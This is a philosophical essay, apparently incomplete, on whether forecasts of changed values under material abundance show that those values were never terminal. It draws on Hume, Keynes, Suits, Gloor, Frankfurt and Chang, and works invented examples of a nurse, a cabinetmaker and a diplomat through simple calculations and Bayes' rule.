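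If Mara could take a pill that ended her distress at other people's pain, her values in a world without scarcity would depend partly on whether she took it. She would have to decide using the values she already had. So when she predicts that she would no longer care much about suffering, she might expect her concern to fade by itself, or to remove it deliberately, or to lose it by mistake. Her remark about the cello fits all three of these very different predictions.

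### The same weights, different conduct

A person's conduct can reverse while they go on caring about exactly the same things to the same degree. Suppose Mara cares about relieving suffering and about a craft, playing the cello well. Give relief a weight of 0.6 and craft a weight of 0.4. The weight is how much she cares about one unit of progress towards an aim, and the marginal return is how much progress one more hour would bring. She gives her next hour to the aim with the larger value of

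weight × marginal return.

With invented figures for the returns, her choice works out like this.

| | Weight | Return under scarcity | Product | Return in abundance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relieving suffering | 0.6 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Craft | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.8 |

Under scarcity, an hour on the ward scores 6 and an hour of cello practice scores 0.8, so the nurse works on the ward. In abundance, the ward scores 0 and practice still scores 0.8, so she plays the cello. Her weights on the two values stay at 0.6 and 0.4. Relieving suffering has become a dormant value, one she still holds but currently has no occasion to act on.

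A nurse whose concern for relieving suffering had really collapsed would show the same change in her diary as Mara. Suppose that in abundance this second nurse's weight on relief falls to 0.05 and her weight on craft rises to 0.95. She also chooses the cello, which scores 1.9 against 0 for nursing. The two nurses would act differently only if suffering came back. If an outbreak raised the return on nursing to 5, the ward would score 3 for Mara and the cello 0.8, so she would go back to work. For the other nurse, the ward would score 0.25 and the cello 1.9, so she would keep practising.

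Mara's actual forecast is harder to interpret, because she expected some grief and loneliness to remain and still pictured herself playing music. If an hour with a lonely neighbour has a return of 1, it scores 0.6, which is lower than the cello's score. It would need a return of about 1.33 to match the cello. So whether her forecast fits a steady concern for suffering depends on how much good an hour of company would do, which she has probably never tried to estimate.

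The calculation does count against her claim that relieving suffering is her only ultimate aim. If it were, its weight would be 1 and the cello's would be 0, and she would have no reason to play except to rest or to comfort someone. Her contented picture of a life with music suggests that she has at least one other aim, though it does not show that the other aim has more weight.

Real attachments are less tidy than this. People divide their time between aims, and the weight they give each one can change with practice or neglect. After fifty years without a patient, Mara's 0.6 might really have dropped. But then life in abundance would have lowered it, and it would still have been 0.6 while she was a nurse.

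### Justice and money

Abundance can affect a value in three ways. There may be nothing left for people to act on or achieve, the value may no longer serve a further purpose, or people may still be able to pursue it but no longer want to. Only the third is a change in what they care about.

Hume argues that people in a world of plenty would never have thought of justice, by which he mainly means the rules of property. Dividing things up serves no purpose if everyone already has more than enough. If you take the fruit I was about to pick, I can reach for another just as good. People already hold air in common, and he suggests that where land was plentiful and water scarce, they might own the water and leave the land in common. He thinks every other social virtue would flourish in such a world of plenty.

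Hume then considers the opposite case, extreme want. After a shipwreck, or in a besieged and starving city, people seize whatever keeps them alive, and nobody blames them for ignoring property. Extreme want suspends the rules of justice just as extreme plenty does. This is a problem for anyone who uses imagined abundance to test whether people sincerely hold their values. Few people would conclude from what a man grabbed on a sinking ship that he had never valued honest dealing at home. The cases are not quite parallel, because survival outweighs justice on the ship, while nothing competes with justice in abundance. But Hume explains both in the same way: the rules have stopped being useful.

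Hume goes further and claims that justice has merit only because it is useful, so where it is useless its very essence disappears. Someone who values fairness for its own sake would disagree and say that a world with nothing to quarrel over just gives fairness nothing to apply to.

Even that conclusion may be premature, because some things would stay scarce. The person interviewed about utopia faced this problem with Jerusalem, which different groups might each want for themselves. The interviewee suggested making exact copies and not revealing which was the original, but the interviewer thought each group would then demand all of them. People would still need a fair way to share whatever they value for being the original. They could also still humiliate or lie to each other, which Hume's rules of property do not cover.

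Keynes distinguished the love of money as a means to the enjoyments of life from the love of money as a possession. Abundance removes most of the reason for the first. He called the second "a somewhat disgusting morbidity" and expected people to say so openly once society no longer needed to encourage those who accumulated capital. He also expected some people to go on chasing wealth blindly.

Most people want money for what it buys, and would stop wanting it in a world without scarcity. A miser wants money for its own sake, as a terminal value, and would still want it there, though hardly anyone thinks the miser's attitude is the better one. Imagining such a world may therefore help show whether a value is terminal, but it is little help in judging whether the value is worth having.

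Keynes also expected abundance to spread gradually to larger and larger groups of people. In the meantime, it would remain reasonable to pursue wealth for others after it had stopped being reasonable to pursue it for oneself. Someone who is already comfortable can therefore go on wanting money for a long time as a means of helping others.

### Achievement and struggle

Suits defined playing a game as a "voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole by hand, but accepts a rule against it because without the rule there would be no golf. *Sports in Utopia*, a Ploughshares essay on Suits's book, applies this definition to carpentry. A carpenter who loved the work would probably go on building houses by hand even if a house could appear in an instant. But everyone would already have a house, so building another would serve no more purpose than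 putting a basketball through a hoop. The carpenter would be playing a game, because building by hand would be a voluntary and unnecessary obstacle. Suits thought playing games was a central part of the ideal of human existence.

Tomas's work would no longer be needed, but it would still give him something to aim at, since he could still cut a joint well or badly. It is less certain that the work would keep its appeal. In the book, the Grasshopper dreams that he persuades people that everything they do is really a game, and each of them vanishes once convinced. Tomas might feel something like this if he came to see making cabinets as a game, or he might just as easily not mind, since chess players don't mind that chess is one.

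Tomas's craft could still have some use in a world like Keynes's if somebody wanted his work in particular. A friend might prefer a chair that Tomas made to an identical one from a machine, and material plenty could not supply that chair without him. It is hard to see how his craft could have any use in the world of *The Grasshopper*, where nobody lacks anything.

Yorke (2018) argues that Suits's case for a utopia of games fails on its own terms because it requires a culture that has left instrumental activity behind, which people cannot now imagine. Tomas's forecast faces a similar difficulty. He can picture his present workshop without the rent, but that is not such a culture, and he has very little to go on if he tries to picture one. The objection is weaker against moderate abundance, which is closer to how some people already live.

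Struggle is unusual because its absence can make people want it more. In *What Makes a Life Significant?*, William James describes visiting the Assembly Grounds at Chautauqua, a lakeside town devoted to study and wholesome recreation. It had a first-class college and, as James put it, the means of satisfying all the necessary lower wants and most of the superfluous higher ones. It had no poverty, drunkenness or crime. James came for a day and happily stayed a week, but when he left, he surprised himself by exclaiming "Ouf! What a relief!" and longing for something savage.

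The philosopher Agnes Callard and the economist Robin Hanson discuss this passage in *Utopia*, an episode of their podcast Minds Almost Meeting. Callard imagines the planners apologising to James for forgetting struggle, and adding an hour a day in which every resident must climb out of a pit. She doubts that this would make him any happier. Hanson suggests that people want to get things because they struggled for them, so the pit is useless unless something depends on climbing out of it. But making people queue before they could go boating would not help, because everyone would know that the planners could have just let them have the boats. Callard comes to think that such a place lacks sacrifice. When people give up nothing for an ideal, they doubt that they have really achieved it.

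On this account, abundance removes the real obstacles people struggle against, and invented obstacles do not fully replace them. The person in the utopia interview partly agreed. They imagined a world of hunter-gatherers where people who prepared badly for winter would seem to die, but would really pass to a land of the ancestors, from which hard work might bring them back. They accepted that something is lost when stakes are artificial, but thought the loss did not remotely compare with the harm real stakes have done, such as a medieval peasant's child dying of smallpox.

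Hanson takes James's relief as support for hidden motives. He thinks people blame their unhappiness on not getting what they say they want, and briefly see that they wanted something else only when they get it. Callard is less sure that anything was hidden, because people may not yet have worked out what they want. In that case, James had no definite values to uncover.

Hanson's explanation is more encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn their real motives by imagining abundance. But James visited Chautauqua, liked it, and was astonished by his reaction when he left. He would hardly have predicted that reaction by imagining the place from home, and Mara, Tomas and Ines can only imagine. It was also only one man's reaction to a week in a town he could leave whenever he liked.

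### Status

Only one person can come first, however plentiful goods become. Keynes separated absolute needs, which people feel whatever others have, from relative needs, which people feel only if satisfying those needs lifts them above others. Absolute needs can be fully satisfied, but relative needs may be insatiable because they rise as people in general become better off. Economists call things "positional goods" when their value to someone depends on how that person's share compares with other people's, as with the highest rank in a profession.

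Ines may therefore have misjudged the effect of abundance. Her nation's standing would lose whatever use it has in the competition for oil and farmland. But countries would still differ in standing, since some would have more admired music, science or football than others. Unlike Carlsmith's ghost, Ines would still live in society, with colleagues and foreign rivals who might have little left to compete for except admiration.

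If Ines's concern faded anyway, it would be because it no longer appealed to her. Her forecast is therefore more informative than Mara's in one respect, since abundance would largely force the change in conduct that Mara predicts but would not force Ines to care less.

Ines's forecast is open to doubt, though. Wei Dai has written that morality and values are largely a status game, and that people avoid the subject because talking about status tends to lower their own. If that is even partly right, Ines may underestimate how much she enjoys her country's rank. Not caring about rank could also be another way to gain status, and she might say that her old ambitions embarrassed her partly because the people she admires would be embarrassed by theirs.

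### Friendship, knowledge and beauty

Friendship seems to lose the least of any value when people imagine a world without scarcity. In Hume's world of plenty, conversation, mirth and friendship are people's only amusement, and he expects every social virtue except justice to increase tenfold. Having lots of pleasant company would not replace a friend, because people want that particular person. But friends would no longer need to lend each other rent money or drive each other to hospital, and people often learn who their friends are through favours like these. If Callard is right about sacrifice, some friendships might feel untested, although friends could still keep secrets, forgive each other and give up an evening.

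Knowledge would lose many of its uses, since nobody needs biology to cure a disease that no longer exists. Whether anything was left to discover would depend on how far the abundance went. In a world like Keynes's, much would still be unknown. If machines already had every answer, people could only rediscover what was already known. That would take nothing from someone who wanted to understand why the night sky is dark, but it would defeat the ambition to be the first to find out, which was partly a desire for a positional good.

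There would still be beautiful things in a world without scarcity, but people might not be able to enjoy them. Keynes reports that his charwoman expected heaven to ring with music and intended to have nothing to do with the singing. He answers that life there would be tolerable only for those who did sing, and that few people can. He thought most of the rich of his day who had independent incomes but no duties or ties had failed disastrously to live well, though he was confident that people would do better with more experience. So someone who had sincerely admired beauty could lose interest in it under abundance because they had never learned to take part in it.

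Mara can at least play the cello, but she plays after work, in the one hour of the day when nobody near her is in pain. She cannot tell from her current life how much she would love playing if she had ten free hours a day and no ward to come home from.

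## Committed and loosely adopted values

Two people may say they value the same thing for its own sake but differ greatly in how firmly they hold that value. One nurse might move to another city because it has a better pain clinic, and be horrified at the thought that she could stop caring. Another might speak sincerely about her patients yet change careers at forty without regret. If both predicted that abundance would end their concern for suffering, their predictions would mean different things.

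### Life goals and life plans

In *The Life-Goals Framework*, Gloor defines a life goal as "a terminal objective toward which someone has successfully adopted an optimizing mindset". An objective is anything the person wants to achieve, including living up to a role or an ideal. Someone with an optimising mindset cares about preventing changes to the objective or to their intention of pursuing it. They pursue it across their whole life, not only at work or in another narrow role, and they look for better ways of reaching it, such as learning new skills or even changing their own psychology.

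If relieving suffering were a life goal for Mara, she would worry that a desk job might make her stop caring about what patients go through. She would think about suffering when she voted or donated money. She would probably have taken the palliative care course by now. Her delay counts against her only a little, because Gloor treats having a life goal as a matter of degree and gives some credit for the intention, even when a person lacks the willpower. The word "successfully" rules out people who only deceive themselves into thinking they care.

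Gloor calls an objective that someone pursues without this mindset a "life plan". Life plans usually serve particular needs, as when an academic career satisfies a person's curiosity and wish for status. People can achieve impressive things through them. One of Gloor's examples is a doctor who cares deeply about saving lives at the hospital but does not plan a career around saving lives or donate to reduce global poverty. He also includes people who mainly like the thought of caring.

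The doctor and someone who mainly likes the thought of caring are very different people to put under one heading. The doctor would still check the dose twice at three in the morning with nobody watching, and the other person might not. The doctor's concern is narrow, but it is for the patients, and it may well be a terminal value.

Gloor thinks people also experience changing a life plan differently from losing a life goal. They can easily see a change of plan as a step in their personal development. Losing a life goal tends to leave a break in their life story, and they may later say that their past self feels like a different person. Someone can replace one life goal with another, but this is a failure by the standard of the old goal.

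The second and third marks seem to fit Tomas badly. He cares about excellence in his own work, and it would be odd to call him half-hearted just because he does nothing to raise the standard of joinery worldwide. Gloor allows for such cases with what he calls trajectory-based life goals, in which a person tries to live up to an ideal day by day. His example is Achilles, who jumps straight into battle because that is what the bravest warrior would do, whereas someone trying to maximise their fame would first ask whether the battle was worth the risk. Being a good parent is a similar goal. Gloor is not entirely satisfied with this account, but without something like it, devoted parents would count as loosely committed because they do not try to maximise anything.

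One reader of the essay argued that the first mark, protecting the aim, didn't need its own entry. Anyone who seriously pursues an aim already has a reason to protect it, since people seldom achieve what they have stopped caring about. The reader also thought that some people with life goals would not mind certain changes to them. They might, for example, be content in advance to fall in love with someone whose honest conversation gradually led them to a different goal. Gloor replied that a life goal can include a procedure for revising it, or have a stable core with flexible parts, which the reader found a clunky way to describe something ordinary. Another reader pointed out that some exceptions go too far, since "pursue this until I don't feel like it anymore" is only a whim.

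The first reader seems right that someone can be committed to a value without guarding it against every change. Commitment depends on which changes the person would mind. Mara, for example, might welcome a change of heart that came from talking to former patients but dread one that came from exhaustion.

Gloor does not think everyone needs a life goal. Life goals can give people meaning, but they also bring responsibility, stress and the possibility of failure. Some can alienate people from their own needs. A person with only life plans might live very well and be easier to live with.

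### When an aim outgrows the need behind it

Gloor's explanation of how life goals form draws on Kaj Sotala's model of the mind as a collection of parts that serve different needs. In this model, many beliefs and emotional reactions, and even people's self-image, are partly strategies for meeting needs. Sotala has suggested that values are concepts people form from situations that rewarded them in the past, and that people come to value those situations for their own sake.

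Suppose Mara started nursing at nineteen, when she was lonely after moving to a new city. Patients thanked her, and she began to think of herself as someone who relieves suffering. Gloor expects that a new identity is more likely to last if it serves a person's needs at first, as this one did. Over time, the part of her that makes long-term plans came to identify with the aim more than with her need for company. Years later, she reported a popular consultant for careless prescribing, and half the ward stopped speaking to her. Keeping quiet would have better served her need for company, but by then she was no longer relieving suffering in order to be liked.

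Gloor's view also explains why even committed people sometimes abandon their life goals under torture or after neglecting themselves for years. Life goals remain part of the same machinery that meets needs, and he describes burnout as that machinery rebelling against the planning parts of the mind. So if Mara gave up nursing after a breakdown, this would not show that she had held her aim loosely. She may have been so committed that she ignored every warning.

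### Whether people choose their commitments

Harry Frankfurt's *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* (2005) approaches commitment through desires that people have but reject. Frankfurt imagines that a desire to kill his beloved son comes to him out of the blue. He has the desire, but he thinks it gives him no reason to act on it, not even a weak reason that stronger ones outweigh. In his view, a desire only presents a person with the problem of what to do about it. They can identify with it, which gives satisfying it some place among their priorities, or dissociate themselves from it and give it none.

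Frankfurt thinks it does not matter where an attitude came from. He rejects Aristotle's view that people are responsible for their characters because they helped to cause them, and holds that people become responsible by identifying with their attitudes now. Even if Mara first took up her aim in order to please a ward sister, it can still be fully hers. But a person can identify with a desire without being committed to it. People identify with desires as minor as wanting a cup of tea, and Frankfurt regards identification as the ordinary condition of most mental life. He says it can amount to weary resignation.

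Caring also involves a long-term personal investment that people often have not chosen, according to *Book Review*, a forum summary of Frankfurt's *The Importance of What We Care About*. When people care enough, they cannot bring themselves to act against what they care about, which Frankfurt calls volitional necessity. In one of his examples, a mother is tempted to abandon her child but finds that she cannot. People in this position do not usually feel overpowered, because the constraint comes from their own will.

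On Frankfurt's view, people mostly discover their deepest commitments rather than choose them. The blog post *Toward Post Cartesian Theology* (2007) quotes him as writing that "there are some things we cannot help caring about". Marta Szabat, in a Polish article, quotes another passage in which he says that people's choices show what they intend their will to be, which may differ from what it is. For example, Ines could resolve to care about her country's standing and later discover that she doesn't.

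In a 1973 passage quoted in *The Life-Goals Framework*, Bernard Williams complained that utilitarianism turns a person into a channel between everybody's projects and the best overall decision. He called this an attack on the person's integrity because it neglects how far someone's actions flow from "the projects and attitudes with which he is most closely identified". Suppose someone calculates that Mara would relieve more suffering by working in a bank and giving away most of her salary. On Gloor's account, she would at least be interested if her life goal were to reduce suffering. Williams's complaint suggests that she could refuse without being any less committed, because she may identify most closely with nursing. Gloor therefore treats seeking more effective means as a sign of commitment, while Williams draws attention to projects that people may not be willing to trade for better results.

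In *Commitment, Reasons, and the Will*, Ruth Chang (2013) gives the will a more active role. She asks where the special reasons in committed relationships come from. In one of her examples, Harry is $50 short of the price of a Broadway ticket. You have no general reason to pay for strangers to go to the theatre, but you may well have a reason to help Harry if he is your friend or your child. A promise triggers a reason because there is already a norm that people should keep their promises. Chang argues that when people make the internal commitments typical of romantic love, the reason rests on the commitment itself rather than on an earlier norm.

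Chang applies a similar idea to careers. Some people have most reason to work on Wall Street and others to teach or go scuba diving. In *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, she doubts that passive facts about their psychology can explain these differences, which seem to express who they are. She thinks people make some considerations into reasons by an act of will. Tomas might once have had equally good reason to make furniture or violins. On this view, he gave himself new reasons by committing himself to furniture. Chang accepts that such a power seems mysterious. If someone could create a reason just by willing it, it is hard to see what would stop them from creating a reason to do something pointless.

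Frankfurt thought that people need to discover limits to what they can care about, because otherwise their decisions would be arbitrary and their will too empty to be their own. *Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity* argues that people can form cares autonomously without first discovering such limits. Gloor takes a position in between. He says that people decide an aim is worth orienting their lives around, but that it may not feel like a decision because they cannot imagine choosing otherwise. He compares this to choosing between a weekend of skiing and one at home. People picture both and keep redescribing them until one feels right, so the weekend at home might go from "warm and cozy" to "lazy and boring". Such redescription can be self-deception, but it also helps people stick to their values when tempted.

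Some of this disagreement may be about different stages of the same process. Tomas could have freely chosen his apprenticeship and every early morning after it, but thirty years later he could not simply decide to stop caring about joints. Chang may therefore be closer to the truth about how some commitments begin, and Frankfurt about what they are like once established. A forecast of what someone would care about in a world of abundance can be accurate or mistaken to the extent that people find their commitments, but to the extent that they make them, Mara's forecast that she would stop caring about suffering might be partly a decision to let that happen.

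Joel Anderson (2003) raises a difficulty for Frankfurt's view in *Autonomy and the Authority of Personal Commitments*. He argues that if a commitment's authority comes only from the person's own will, it is hard to explain the hold it has when people seem to betray themselves. Suppose Ines takes a well-paid job lobbying for a rival government and, over two comfortable years, stops caring about her own country. She no longer has the concern she is supposed to have betrayed, yet an old colleague might tell her that she has let herself down, and she might suspect that he is right. Anderson looks for the source of this authority in relations between people. Commitments can involve others, but this account may not cover private ones, such as Tomas's standards in a workshop where nobody would ever know if he betrayed them.

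### Convictions and two ways of reflecting

In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor defines a conviction as an opinion that a person safeguards against drift. People who reflect conservatively start with some convictions and hold on to them. At the extreme, they have made up their minds and gain nothing from further moral reflection. People who reflect open-mindedly try to learn as much as they can without favouring any view. Most people fall in between, and may be conservative about one question and open-minded about another. Mara could enter Gloor's ideal thinking environment sure that suffering matters, but with no idea how much weight to give insect suffering.

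Open-minded reflection must eventually become more conservative, or it would never produce an answer. If there were a single correct morality, people could form convictions once they knew enough to recognise it. Gloor doubts that there is one, so he sees no ideal moment for everyone to form convictions. People who plan to reflect must first decide whether to do it alone, which arguments to hear first and how far to alter their own minds. These decisions already require convictions about how to reason. He asks why people who trust themselves with these decisions shouldn't also trust a direct conviction, such as that they want to live for others. They probably know more about whether they want to live that way than about how to design experiments in virtual reality.

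People may end up with under-defined values, with no single answer to what they want, however carefully they reflect. Gloor compares this to wanting to be athletically fit. A marathon runner and a sprinter are both fit, and the idea of fitness doesn't determine which to become. One athlete may feel strongly drawn to marathons while another is indifferent, and neither has made a mistake.

Under-defined values are often harmless, because a more exact answer would not change what the person does. Gloor thinks they become a problem if the person would have reflected differently had they known they might end up with under-defined values. For instance, someone might avoid forming convictions because they assume the right answer will eventually become clear. If they learned that it might never become clear, they might start trusting their own intuitions sooner.

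A person can be committed to a value that isn't fully defined. Mara may have no answer to whether one person's agony is worse than mild discomfort for a million people, and the facts about her may not determine one, but she could still give up her savings to prevent either. A value can also be definite but loosely held. For example, someone who sets out to visit every station on a railway line might forget about it when they take up a new hobby.

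### Whether convictions are safe

Wei Dai objected to Gloor's defence of early convictions in a comment on the essay. He was confused about several questions that seemed highly relevant to morality, including what consciousness is, and he expected that intelligence-enhancing technologies might one day let him think of many new arguments. He asked how it could be right or safe to form moral convictions in the meantime. He also did not see how he could form them even if he wanted to, because a persuasive argument might later change his mind. The only protection he could think of was to stop himself from hearing such arguments or being moved by them, which seemed like a dangerous hack that could damage his whole system of beliefs.

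Gloor answered that he meant something much milder. People with a conviction are very confident that they won't change their minds, and they would object if it happened in a way they did not endorse. For example, he does not expect ever to like beetroot, but if he joined a group that thought eating it was cool and peer pressure eventually gave him a taste for it, he would not mind much. It would be much worse if peer pressure changed his moral convictions, though he could stay open to changing them through a process he endorsed.

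He also thought that whether to wait before forming convictions depends on the question. He would wait on consciousness, since that question does not seem urgent and he is still confused about it. But people have to choose now how far to live for others, and he does not think that choice depends much on future technology. He admitted that someone who decided without meeting people in hardship, or reading the best arguments on both sides, could miss something important, but people can do both today.

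This deals well with the worry about closing one's mind. It is less reassuring about safety, because people cannot easily judge how likely they are to be persuaded by arguments nobody has thought of yet.

Wei Dai pressed this point when the two argued again in 2025, in the comments on a forum post called *Reminder*. He asked why anyone should lock in assumptions about how to reason when future tools might first let them see what they would conclude if they adopted those assumptions and thought for a hundred years. Gloor would presumably not tell someone with an IQ of 100, or someone living a thousand years ago, to settle such questions by their current intuitions. So why should he not wait until he had an IQ of 200, or for another thousand years?

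In reply, Gloor wrote that some areas of philosophy already seemed clear to him, and that he found it hard to see how they could become muddled again. He also saw drawbacks to waiting. He doubted that he would have put the same energy into philosophy if he had expected to stay uncertain about most of it, and he thought that people with strong values notice useful projects that others overlook. He added that a version of Wei Dai with an IQ of 200 might see many more considerations and still feel just as disoriented. He then asked whether Wei Dai was really imagining what it is like to be strongly attached to particular values. For people who are, he wrote, forming convictions can be "more like a discovery about who we are" than a careful choice.

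Gloor had also said that he was not very worried because hardly anyone had challenged the main arguments in his essays. Another commenter replied that the online communities where he published had relied heavily on a theory of knowledge for more than a decade without noticing its weak points. Gloor then withdrew that wording and claimed only that the burden of proof was no longer on him, and that people who called him overconfident had no better grounds for their position than he had for his.

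Gloor's point about motivation shows that convictions are useful, but a mistaken conviction could motivate someone just as well. Wei Dai's comparison with the past is a strong argument against committing to a theory permanently. It is weaker as advice about how to live, since nobody in the year 1025 could have waited a thousand years to decide what mattered. Wei Dai could answer that they should have acted on their best guess while remaining open to revising it. That seems reasonable, and it would mean that holding a value loosely is sometimes wise. If Tomas is unsure whether to devote his whole life to craftsmanship, he can sincerely value it while staying ready to change his mind.

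### Terminal and committed are separate properties

Gloor defines a life goal as a terminal aim to which a person is committed. A life plan lacks the commitment and usually serves some need. However, people also hold some terminal aims loosely and are committed to some aims that they don't value for their own sake.

Whether a person values something for its own sake depends on why they want it, while their commitment to it depends on what they would do to keep wanting it and to act on it. *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason* makes a related distinction, arguing against treating commitments of the will as endorsements of principles, partly because people sometimes act against principles they endorse. If endorsement and commitment can differ in this way, a person can sincerely approve of an end without being committed to it.

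With a few more invented details, the three examples fill all four combinations.

| | Committed | Loosely adopted |
|---|---|---|
| **Terminal** | Tomas's craftsmanship | Mara's cello |
| **Instrumental** | Ines's concern for her nation's standing | Tomas's website |

Tomas once refused a job managing a furniture factory at twice his income because he was afraid he would stop noticing bad joints. He repairs friends' shelves without being asked, and at fifty-two he started evening classes in a technique he had never mastered. If someone gave him a perfect cabinet, he would still want to make his own. An observer could see that he gives up money and sleep for this value, pursues it outside work, and would be alarmed if he found himself caring less.

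Mara plays the cello for its own sake. She does not want to perform, and she would rather play after work than take a pill that relaxed her just as well. But during one bad winter she went two months without playing, and only noticed when a string broke. If she injured her hand, she would be sorry for a while and perhaps join a choir. When she has time to play, she accepts no substitute, but she gives up little to make time.

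Suppose Ines, whose grandmother lived through an occupation, wants her nation to have high standing only because she believes that nobody invades a country the whole world admires. She has turned down better-paid work, argues for her country even on holiday, and gets angry with herself when the cause bores her. She has all three marks of Gloor's optimising mindset, but her aim is not terminal, so it does not count as a life goal by his definition. If her country became permanently safe in some other way, and she trusted the new arrangement, she would stop pursuing high standing, which would show that it was a means.

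That sign might take years to appear. If Sotala is right about how values form, Ines could come to love her country's standing for its own sake after working for it so long. She could also value it because of her parents and her language, and that value would be neither terminal nor instrumental. The table has no category for such a value, but she could still hold it firmly or loosely.

Gloor describes a woman with agoraphobia, a fear of leaving home, who has built her life around happy moments near her house. He suspects that her aim is a way of coping with the fear, even though she is devoted to it. Her case shows that someone can be committed to a goal without knowing that it is a means to something else. But Gloor finds it hard to say what makes an identity unhealthily limiting, and he leans heavily towards respecting people's goals.

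Tomas's website is the simplest case. Every Friday he spends an hour photographing cabinets for it because it brings in orders. If orders came without the website, he would stop taking the photographs that week, and if he forgot he had ever taken them, he would lose nothing he cared about.

Observers can misread the signs of commitment. Wei Dai mentions a Chinese tradition of filial piety, or devotion to one's parents, that grew so extreme that people held up as a moral example someone who had cut off a piece of their flesh to make medicine for a sick parent. He attributes this to competition for status. Another commenter on *Reminder* answered that people at the time believed such medicine worked, so the act was much like donating an organ today. The sacrifice could have come from love, a wish for admiration, or both. It would be stronger evidence of commitment if the person had made it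 in secret and nobody had ever found out. Experiments on attitude strength test firmness more directly, but few can involve a sacrifice this large.

Observers can also underestimate people's commitment to a value that has required little sacrifice. Someone who has never had to give anything up for their country may be as committed as Ines but have had no chance to show it. People may refuse to listen to criticism because they are devoted to a value or just because they fear looking foolish.

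Mara's professed aim is harder to classify than her cello playing. She lost friends by reporting the consultant, which suggests that she is committed to her patients, but she did it at work. If she never thought about suffering outside the hospital, she would be much like Gloor's doctor. She would care about the patients themselves, but only until the end of her shift. To find out whether her concern went further, one would have to know what she does with her savings and how she would feel about a promotion that took her away from the ward for good.

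## Whether a predicted change shows that a value was never terminal

Mara lost friends by reporting a careless consultant. She also expects that in lasting abundance she would stop building her life around relieving suffering. People in quite different positions could make the same forecast, and a sceptic who takes it as evidence that relieving suffering was never one of their terminal values would be right about only some of them.

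### Seven explanations

Someone who predicts that they would value something different in a world without scarcity may be right for several reasons, or may be wrong. The table pairs each explanation with a question that helps distinguish it from the others.

| Explanation | Question to ask the person |
|---|---|
| The value was instrumental | If you could get what it brings in some other way, would you still want it? |
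| It was terminal but weak | Do you choose it for its own sake when it is free, and drop it when it costs a little? |
| It is dormant | If an occasion came back, would you act on it? |
| It rested on a false belief | Is there a fact that would change your mind today if you learned it? |
| It was under-defined | If you thought it over again in another way you trust, would you reach the same answer? |
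| It was terminal and committed, and something would really replace it | Do you mind the change now, and would you prevent it if you could? |
| The forecast is wrong | What happened to people whose lives changed in a similar way? |

If Ines wants her nation admired only to keep it safe, her value is instrumental and the sceptic is right about her. Mara's love of the cello is terminal but weak.

A false belief can support a terminal value as well as an instrumental one. Suppose Ines cares about her nation because she thinks it is a single people with a thousand years of unbroken history, and historians show that a nineteenth-century publisher invented most of that history. She might stop caring about the nation's standing even though she had valued it for its own sake. Reading about the invention could change her mind today, without abundance.

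If Mara's values are under-defined, her forecast may depend only on which kind of reflection she imagined. Also, someone who strongly minds the prospect of losing a value is probably committed to it. For example, a parent who expected a drug to end their love for their child would do almost anything to avoid taking it.

Several explanations can be true of one person. Tomas may love well-cut joints for their own sake, rely on the need to pay rent to get him into the workshop by seven, and be mistaken about how he would spend a free decade. If a value is instrumental, that supports the sceptic's conclusion that it was never terminal, but not the conclusion that it was loosely held. If it is terminal but weak, that supports only the second conclusion.

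### What sort of change the person predicts

Even if Mara's forecast is accurate, it doesn't show what would happen to her old value. She might stop caring about suffering and care about music instead. She might still care about suffering but also come to value music, and spend most of her time on it. Or she might refine her old value, realising that she had always minded people suffering alone the most, and spend her days with grieving friends. In each case she could truthfully tell an interviewer that she valued something different, but she would have lost the old value only if music had replaced it. Her actual forecast, of friends and the cello, is consistent with all three cases.

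The sceptic would be right that Mara had really valued music all along, and that abundance merely revealed it, only if she was bound to end up with music. A child who hates every kind of violence could grow up to be a pacifist, or he could decide that only a strong police force keeps people safe, depending on what he lives through. If both were open to him at six, saying that he was a pacifist all along explains nothing. Likewise, suppose Mara would take up the cello seriously in abundance because her neighbours play in a quartet, and would have taken up gardening if they had grown dahlias. Then neither music nor gardening was her hidden aim while she worked on the ward.

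### The inference in numbers

The forecast could still be some evidence about how firmly Mara holds her value. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people say, as she does, that they value relieving suffering for its own sake, and that 40 of them have adopted the value loosely while 60 are committed to it. Before anyone answers a question, the chance that a given person holds it loosely is 0.4.

Now ask them whether they would value something different in lasting abundance. Suppose that 80% of the loose holders say yes. Suppose that 40% of the committed holders also say yes, mostly because they expect to find nobody who needs them. That makes 32 loose holders and 24 committed ones who predict a change. By Bayes' rule, which gives the chance of an explanation once some evidence has come in,

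P(loose | predicts change) = (0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.32 / 0.56 ≈ 0.57.

The forecast has moved the chance from 0.4 to 0.57, which is not much better than a coin toss.

Suppose the interviewer had instead asked the same 100 people, "If someone were suffering there, would you still care?" Let 60% of the loose holders and 10% of the committed ones answer no. Then

P(loose | would not care) = (0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.80.

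| Answer | Loose holders | Committed holders | Chance that the person is a loose holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts a change | 32 | 24 | 0.57 |
| Predicts no change | 8 | 36 | 0.18 |
| Would not care | 24 | 6 | 0.80 |
| Would still care | 16 | 54 | 0.23 |

The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely one group is to give an answer than the other. People who hold the value loosely are twice as likely as committed people to predict a change, but six times as likely to say they would not care if someone were suffering, so the second answer is stronger evidence that the value is loosely held. A committed nurse might predict a change simply because she expects abundance to leave her with no patients to treat, but that gives her no reason to say she would ignore a person in pain.

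An interviewer who guessed each person's group from the forecast would get 68 of the 100 people right. The interviewer would get 78 right by guessing from the question about suffering, and 60 by calling everyone committed without asking anything.

The result also depends on the interviewer's starting estimate. Tomas turned down twice his income to stay at his bench, so an interviewer might start with only a 0.1 chance that he holds his value loosely. With the same response rates, his predicting a change would raise that chance to 0.18. The interviewer might also ask a question that restores the occasion for his work, such as whether he would care how he made a chair that a friend needed. Answering no to that question alone would raise the chance from 0.1 to only 0.40. Other evidence about a person can outweigh what they say about an imagined world.

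Asking Mara both questions and multiplying works only if, among people of the same kind, one answer does not influence the other. If she predicted a change and said she would not care, the calculation would give 0.89. But someone who has just said they would lose interest may then say they would not care, merely to be consistent.

People are also ashamed to admit that they would ignore someone in pain. If shame led 90% of the loose holders to say they would care, their answers would match those of the committed holders, and the question would be useless. Answering yes doesn't show why the person cares, either. Someone who values relief for its own sake, but not very much, could honestly say yes.

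### The young Russian

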